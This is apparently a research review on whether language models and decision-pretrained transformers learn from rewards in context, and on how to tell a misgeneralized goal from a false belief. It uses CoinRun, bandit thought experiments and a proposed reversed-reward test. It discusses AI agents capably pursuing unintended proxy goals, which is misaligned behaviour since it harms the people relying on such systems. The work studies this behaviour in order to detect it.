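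A better test would use a task in which only the rewards identify the right answer. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes one in which a model rewrites a paragraph to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a metaphor, and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. The paper uses simulated conversations of this kind to study how feedback changes a model's internal activations. Flipping the feedback would show whether the model's rewriting depends on that feedback.

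Kwon and colleagues conclude from their results that the models are doing ordinary in-context learning, not reinforcement learning. They compare rewards to the labels in an earlier experiment by Min and colleagues, in which examples in a prompt still helped when their labels were random. But improvement under random rewards is weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because it can also occur when reinforcement learning updates a language model's weights. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of one model on identical responses with identical random rewards, and one gained more than the other on average, so such gains must depend partly on what the model had already learned. Flipped rewards are a stronger test, because wrong attempts consistently get the higher reward.

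### Evidence of learning from rewards in the prompt

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put past attempts and their rewards in a language model's prompt, and told the model either to try something completely different or to aim for a higher reward. In *Reward Is Enough*, they argue that reinforcement learning occurs in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the claim that the model can maximise a numerical reward, but calls the reinforcement learning "apparent".

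One of their tasks was the Game of 24, which requires combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts when it alternated between the two instructions, compared with 49% for 50 independent attempts. The model generated its own rewards by scoring each step of its solutions, so the rewards contained no outside information. They could still help because checking whether two remaining numbers can make 24 is easier than finding a full solution.

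Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero. But a zero differs from a missing reward, because a model instructed to seek higher rewards may infer from a row of zeros that all its attempts failed, including the good ones. Song and colleagues also removed the rewards and always asked the model for something different. Performance was significantly worse, but this test changed the instructions as well as the rewards. The researchers did not test flipped rewards.

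In another experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles alone. The reward was a form of recall, which measures how much of the real abstract appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44, while the model with rewards in its prompt reached 0.59 after 200 rounds. The papers came out after the model's training data ended, so it could not have remembered the abstracts, which makes this some of the paper's best evidence for learning from reward. But longer abstracts will tend to score higher on recall. A comparison with random rewards would show how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from other changes over the 200 rounds, such as growing length.

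Song and colleagues also randomly labelled earlier responses with a reward of 1 or 10 and measured how much attention Qwen3-32B's attention heads (the components that draw on earlier parts of the text) gave to each response. Attention was correlated with the reward in 29% of the 2,048 heads they examined, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This shows that the rewards affect the model's processing, but not that they cause its improvement. Kwon and colleagues' second reading also predicts some effect of this kind.

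### Rewards in classification tasks

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, did reverse the feedback. Their models sorted queries, such as questions to a bank, into categories without seeing a list of the options. After each answer, the prompt stated in words whether it was right. In one method, which randomly included about a tenth of past answers in each prompt, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B changed as follows:

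| Feedback in the prompt | Banking77 (77 categories) | CLINC150 (150 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the run, no past answers | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Past answers without feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Past answers with true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Past answers with reversed feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Only correct answers, marked as correct | 66.0% | 81.4% |

These figures don't fit Monea and colleagues' description of the gains without feedback or with reversed feedback as negligible. With reversed feedback, the model still made 38% of the normal gain on Banking77 and 60% on CLINC150. Like Kwon and colleagues' models, it benefited from past attempts even when the feedback was wrong. True feedback also helped considerably, adding 15 and 19 points to what the model achieved without feedback.

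The best results came from removing wrong answers before they reached the model. The filter is ordinary code that does part of the learning, so the model only has to imitate correct examples. Similarly, Kwon and colleagues found that on their coding tasks, prompts with the highest-reward attempts worked better than prompts with the lowest-reward ones.

Monea and colleagues also replaced the category names with arbitrary codes that gave no clue to their meaning. Without feedback, the models learned nothing. When the prompt included only the past answers that were correct, Llama's accuracy on Banking77 rose from 2.0% to 45.4%. When it included every past answer with true feedback, accuracy stayed at about 2%, although that method had also worked poorly with the real names. So the models needed feedback once the names were uninformative, but Llama made better use of it when the wrong answers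 were left out.

### Whether the results conflict

Most of these results are compatible. Past attempts help on their own, and rewards help further when the model can't evaluate the attempts itself. Kwon and colleagues mostly used tasks whose descriptions already specify what a good answer is, whereas in tasks that match queries to arbitrary codes, the query gives few clues to the right code. The wording of the feedback also matters, since flipped rewards did more harm when they were given as words than as numbers.

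The results conflict most clearly on ScienceWorld. Song and colleagues found that performance dropped with zero rewards, whereas Kwon and colleagues found no clear change with random or missing ones. But the prompts differed. Song and colleagues gave a reward after each action, so the prompt showed which action had made progress. Kwon and colleagues' instructions referred to the total reward for each episode, which gives much less information about individual actions. The disagreement may also come from the choice of model or from limited precision. Song and colleagues' method scored 5 points higher than the next-best method (88 versus 83 out of 100), and an effect of that size would fit within both of Kwon and colleagues' intervals for ScienceWorld.

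Larger models might also respond differently. Monea and colleagues found that performance rose with size across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but they altered the feedback only for Llama 3.1 8B. Kwon and colleagues say that models with more than 100 billion parameters remain untested.

### What carries over to decision-pretrained transformers

Rewards in the prompt probably affect DPTs more than they affect language models, because the two are trained on different data. In ordinary text, numerical scores seldom determine what comes next, but earlier passages often recur, so a language model can predict text well by copying and making little use of scores. In Lee and colleagues' basic bandit data, only the payouts identify the best arm, so a DPT that didn't use them could not get its loss below about 1.6, the loss from guessing. Kwon and colleagues say their claims don't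 cover models trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning.

The method of altering rewards carries over and would work especially well in this bandit. Suppose a context contains 20 pulls of each of five arms, with average payouts of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Subtracting every payout from 1 reverses the ranking. The new context is as typical of pretraining as the old one, because pretraining drew the arms' average payouts uniformly between 0 and 1 and the noise was symmetric. An exactly fitted DPT would switch from the best arm to the worst and lose 0.8 per pull. If the experimenter instead shuffled the payouts among all 100 pulls, the arms would look alike, and choosing among them at random would lose 0.4 per pull on average. A DPT that kept choosing the original best arm in both cases could not be relying on rewards. A model pretrained on expert data might keep choosing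 that arm if it had the most pulls.

In grid rooms such as Dark Room, the experimenter could move the reward in the record from the goal to another visited square and see where the model goes. Flipping the rewards would be unsuitable there because it would put a 1 on every visited square except the goal, which never happened in pretraining.

An experimenter could also flip or randomise the rewards in Vintix II's demonstrations while keeping the actions fixed, as in Kwon and colleagues' second experiment.

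## Whether failure on a new task reveals a wrong goal or a wrong belief

A model that acts competently on a new task but earns little reward may have the wrong goal, or it may have a false belief about where the reward is. Better information corrects a false belief, but it can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans with a biased model of reward. If its model of how the world works improves, it may plan more competently towards the wrong goal. For a DPT, neither success nor failure on a new task is enough to distinguish a wrong goal from a false belief, although a carefully designed test could rule out some explanations.

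### Definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. They call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the one the agent appears to optimise the behavioural objective. (An earlier version of their paper called the problem "objective robustness failure".)

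To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two ways of explaining a trajectory $\tau$, which is the sequence of states and actions in an episode:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first treats the trajectory as the work of an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, while the second treats it as the output of a "device" $d$, a policy that need not optimize anything. The $\eta$ terms are prior probabilities. If test reward is low and the agent explanation is more probable on average, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. Langosco and colleagues checked this on paths they constructed in a 20 × 20 grid. The method gave the agent explanation a probability above 99.9% when the path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and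 about 7% when the path mostly wandered at random.

The formula allows for many possible rewards but does not account for what the agent might believe, so an agent that heads for the old goal because it falsely believes the reward is still there will count as pursuing a different reward.

Shah and colleagues extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning and add a condition. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning makes it do the task well, and they count its behaviour as consistent with a goal if it already performs that task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. This definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want to pursue one.

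Later definitions of goal misgeneralization vary in strictness. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to be optimal for the training objective during training, and then optimal for a different objective in new situations where it does very badly on the original. The paper distinguishes the true environment from the agent's subjective model of it, but its definition doesn't use the subjective model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* more loosely describes a model drawing "incorrect general lessons from its training data", which fits a false belief as well as a wrong goal.

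### The CoinRun experiment

The agent that ran past the coin was playing CoinRun, a simple video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin to random places.

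An agent that ignores the coin can still touch it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than the estimate for an invisible one, so seeing it may have had some effect. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes, and found that the agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

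Langosco and colleagues made goal misgeneralization much less common by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to reach coins anywhere.

The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right, since either goal would explain its original behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall. The coin's presence made no discernible difference to its estimates.

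The critic's output is close to a belief about reward, and here it was false, because standing at the wall earned nothing once the coin had moved. So CoinRun, the standard example of a wrong goal, also involves a wrong belief, although the agent didn't act on it. The agent had no memory and no record of its rewards, so nothing that happened during a test could have corrected the belief. A DPT has such a record, which makes it better for telling wrong beliefs from wrong goals.

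### What would count as an instance in a DPT

A DPT might keep searching the left half of Dark Room efficiently when the goal is on the right. This meets Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization if a little fine-tuning would teach the DPT to search on the right.

However, a system whose only fault is its prior can also meet the definition. In the three-armed bandit where arm 3 was never the best arm in pretraining, an exact posterior sampler only ever pulls arms 1 and 2. Its pulls are ideal for the goal "earn as much as possible from arms 1 and 2", and a few examples with arm 3 as the label would probably correct it. But the sampler always takes the best action for the task it has drawn, so it has the right goal and fails because its prior excludes tasks where arm 3 is best.

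(Shah and colleagues wanted their own examples to involve a non-trivial goal. When arms 1 and 2 pay the same, this one is trivial, but it would not be if they paid differently and the sampler found the better one.)

One of Shah and colleagues' examples already involves learning from context. They gave the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables. The model was supposed to ask for the unknown values and then answer. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first replied "What's 6?", although the instructions said to answer once all the values were known. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering. But the model may equally have inferred that the task always includes a question, since all ten examples did, and that would be a wrong belief about what the user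 wanted.

A DPT's intended objective is also somewhat unclear, since its loss contains no reward term. In the three-armed bandit, the sampler that never pulls arm 3 predicts the pretraining labels as well as any model could. Applying Langosco and colleagues' definition would mean comparing the sampler's behaviour with a reward it was never trained to maximise.

### Does success show that a model pursues reward?

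Someone who thinks a successful DPT pursues reward might argue as follows:

1. The model does well on new tasks.
2. Doing well on those tasks requires using the rewards in the context.
3. Using rewards in this way is pursuing reward.

Good evidence supports the claim about new tasks for held-out goals in Dark Room and for bandits with different noise, but not for new rewards in robot control. Whether success requires using rewards depends on the experiment. It does in Lee and colleagues' basic bandit, where the model can identify the best arm only from the payouts, but not in Dark Room with rearranged actions, where the goal never moves. The argument then depends on whether using rewards amounts to pursuing them.

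A thought experiment suggests that it doesn't. Take the same network, the same bandits and the same contexts, but label every example with the worst arm instead of the best. Subtracting every payout from 1, which reverses the ranking of the arms, turns one training problem into the other. If both networks fit their data exactly,

$$M_{\text{worst}}(a \mid D) = M_{\text{best}}(a \mid 1 - D)$$

where $1 - D$ is the context $D$ with its payouts reversed in this way. The two networks extract the same information from the rewards, reach the same loss and explore equally well. The difference is in what they earn. Always pulling the worst arm for 500 rounds gives a regret of about 333. Since Lee and colleagues' model came within about 20 of the best possible result, its counterpart would come equally close to the worst, with a regret of about 313, almost twice that of random pulls.

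Other labels separate using rewards from pursuing them even further. Suppose the label is the arm numbered one higher than the best arm, with arm 1 following arm 5. Given plenty of pulls of every arm, a network trained on this label would have to identify the best arm perfectly to choose the next one. It would then earn about 0.42 per pull, slightly less than the 0.5 from choosing at random. Nobody would say that this network was pursuing rewards, even though it used them very well to find the best arm.

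Nobody appears to have trained these networks, but the symmetry argument holds however they are trained, as long as the fit is exact. The argument shows that an experiment can establish that a DPT responds to reward without establishing that it pursues reward.

### Goals as what behaviour brings about

The best reply is that a goal is whatever a system's behaviour reliably brings about. On this view, the ordinary DPT pursues reward and the network trained on worst arms avoids it, even though both read rewards equally well. Shah and colleagues' definition takes this approach. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the examples so far conclusively show only "behavioral or functional goal misgeneralization", but adds that the contrast with "actual" goals may be misplaced. A capable system that behaves as if it had a harmful goal is functionally misaligned,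 whatever is represented inside it.

This reply rescues the third premise only by weakening the conclusion. If a goal is what behaviour reliably brings about, a system's goal depends on the range of situations considered. On its pretraining tasks, a DPT pretrained without arm 3 as a label brings about both high reward and pulls of arms 1 and 2. Those tasks can't show which of the two is its goal, and in the test task, pulling arms 1 and 2 no longer brings high reward. Shah and colleagues accept this consequence, noting that their definition makes goals depend on the environment, so a system has no unique goal.

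Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of the problem. It arises when two objectives favour the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere. If the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. So success on a new task is evidence that an agent pursues reward rather than some other goal only if that other goal would have led it to fail the task.

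A goal described in terms of behaviour is still useful if it predicts choices nobody has observed yet. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents trained to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. They put two objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. For each agent, they then scored every object, with higher scores for objects the agent was more likely to choose. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

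Training didn't require this consistency, so it is good evidence that "the agent prefers these objects" describes something real. Nobody seems to have tested a DPT this way, but an experimenter could offer it pairs of rewards of different sizes, fit scores to its choices on some pairs, and use those scores to predict its choices on the rest.

Even consistent behaviour can be easy to misdescribe. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the behaviour in a simpler environment and traced it to the colour channel of the image that the agent had arbitrarily learned to use to detect its goal.

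### Does failure show a wrong goal?

A system can pursue reward competently under false beliefs. This weakens the opposite argument, that a model which acts competently on a new task, sees the rewards and still earns little must be pursuing something other than reward.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example in which the goal is correct by assumption. A medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how often each one works and what the patients' blood pressure is. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug has artificially fixed. Two causal models fit everything the AI has observed:

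| Causal model | Success rate of treatment 0 | Success rate of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The true one | 20% | 80% |
| The alternative | 80% | 40% |

An AI that had learned the alternative model would choose treatment 0 and help 20% of patients when it could have helped 80%. An observer who saw only these choices might suspect it of trying to harm patients, when it was trying to help them but had the wrong model. Bellot and colleagues hold the goal fixed and vary the beliefs, while Friedl and colleagues' result varies the goal. In both cases, behaviour in training does not determine behaviour afterwards.

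The same doubt applies to the agent that kept following a misleading bot despite negative rewards, which Shah and colleagues present as a clear case of goal misgeneralization. Every bot in its training visited the spheres in the right order. A reward-seeker that had learned this perfectly would assign zero probability to being penalised for following a bot, so its posterior would be undefined if that happened. The agent may have learned the goal of following bots, or it may have sought reward but been unable to represent the possibility of a misleading bot.

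Fixing a failure doesn't reveal its cause either. Training with more varied bots might work by teaching the agent that bots can be wrong, or by stopping it from acquiring the goal of following them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar case for agents that choose intermediate targets. Reducing their false beliefs about which targets are feasible should make them both less incompetent and less likely to pursue wrong goals.

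In the three-armed bandit with no prior on arm 3, belief and goal become impossible to separate by watching choices. Imagine two systems:

- The first values all reward equally, but is certain that arm 3 pays only 20% of the time.
- The second knows that arm 3 pays 80% of the time, but places no value on rewards from it.

If the two agents have the same beliefs about arms 1 and 2 and choose between them in the same way, they will make the same choices after every history. The first can never learn that arm 3 is good, however often it gives a reward, and the second would gain nothing from knowing this.

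The problem isn't confined to a prior of zero. A system that maximises expected reward after seeing a context $D$ chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_\tau P(\tau)\, P(D \mid \tau)\, w_\tau\, R_\tau(a)$$

where $P(\tau)$ is the prior probability of task $\tau$, $R_\tau(a)$ is the expected reward and $w_\tau$ is how much the system values reward in that task. Only the product of $P(\tau)$ and $w_\tau$ affects the choice. A system that gives the arm-3 task a prior of 0.1% and values all reward equally will therefore behave exactly like one that gives it a prior of 50% and values its reward 1/999 as much. No amount of evidence in the context will distinguish them.

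Unlike an ordinary observer, an experimenter who pretrains a DPT controls how often each task occurs, and can therefore calculate how much evidence an accurate learner should need before it changes its behaviour.

### A test that separates the explanations

One possible test uses a bandit with three arms that pay 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, in some order. The experimenter pretrains several DPTs that differ only in how often arm 3 is the best arm in their pretraining tasks, for example in 10%, 0.1% or none of them. The pretraining contexts contain random pulls, so how often an arm was pulled doesn't indicate whether it is the best one.

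At test, the experimenter supplies a context with equally many pulls of each arm, and the model takes its most probable action. In the original context, arms 1, 2 and 3 pay 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. To reverse the sign of the rewards, the experimenter changes every payout of 1 to 0 and every 0 to 1, so that arm 3 now pays 80% of the time. (The earlier bandit, with payout probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, would not work here, because reversing it would produce two good arms.)

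The table gives the predictions of three explanations, none of which has been tested. A reward-pursuing model with a general learning procedure picks the arm that has paid best, regardless of its pretraining. A nearest-task matcher updates its beliefs over the pretraining tasks by Bayes' rule and picks the arm most likely to be best. A model with a fixed proxy goal picks the better of arms 1 and 2 and ignores payouts from arm 3.

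| Pretraining tasks where arm 3 is best | Pulls of each arm | Rewards | Reward pursuit | Nearest-task matching | Fixed proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 0.1% or none | 10 or 50 | Original | Arm 1 | Arm 1 | Arm 1 |
| 10% | 10 | Reversed | Arm 3 | Arm 3 | Arm 2 |
| 0.1% | 10 | Reversed | Arm 3 | Arm 2 | Arm 2 |
| 0.1% | 50 | Reversed | Arm 3 | Arm 3 | Arm 2 |
| None | 50 | Reversed | Arm 3 | Arm 2 | Arm 2 |

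The predictions for nearest-task matching come from comparing the true task with its closest rival, in which arm 2 pays 80% of the time and arm 3 pays 50%. Ten pulls of each arm multiply the odds in favour of the true task by 64. If arm 3 is best in 10% of pretraining tasks, those odds go from 4.5 to 1 against to 14 to 1 in favour. If arm 3 is best in 0.1% of pretraining tasks, the odds start at about 500 to 1 against and are still 8 to 1 against after ten pulls of each arm. After 50 pulls of each, they are about 2 million to 1 in favour.

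If a model switches from arm 2 to arm 3 at about the calculated point, its earlier mistakes probably came from a wrong belief. If it still picks arm 2 after 50 pulls, even though pretraining included some arm-3 tasks, it is more likely to be pursuing a fixed proxy. Reversing the rewards also reveals cruder habits, such as always picking arm 1.

A fixed proxy is most likely to develop when arm-3 tasks are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary reward training permits goal misgeneralization when too few training levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal, because a policy that always follows the proxy is still approximately optimal. A DPT trained on labels has a similar weakness. If arm 3 is best in 0.1% of tasks, a network that gives it a probability of 0.1% in every context, and is otherwise perfect, has an average loss of only about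 0.008 on long contexts. A pretraining set of 100,000 examples would contain about 100 arm-3 tasks, which may be too few for the network to learn from. A model that fails to switch could therefore have a wrong goal or a poorly learned posterior. Repeating the test with more pretraining data would help distinguish these explanations, since a poorly learned posterior should improve.

When pretraining contains no arm-3 tasks, the test can identify a general learning procedure, but choices alone can't distinguish a false belief from indifference to arm 3. Yang and Chen's modified DPT offers one possible way to tell them apart, because its policy receives a prediction of each arm's average payout. The experimenter could overwrite the prediction for arm 3 with 0.8. If the policy then chose arm 3, a false belief would be the better explanation for its earlier failure. If it didn't, the result would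 be ambiguous, because a policy never trained with arm 3 as a label may have learned to ignore predictions about it.
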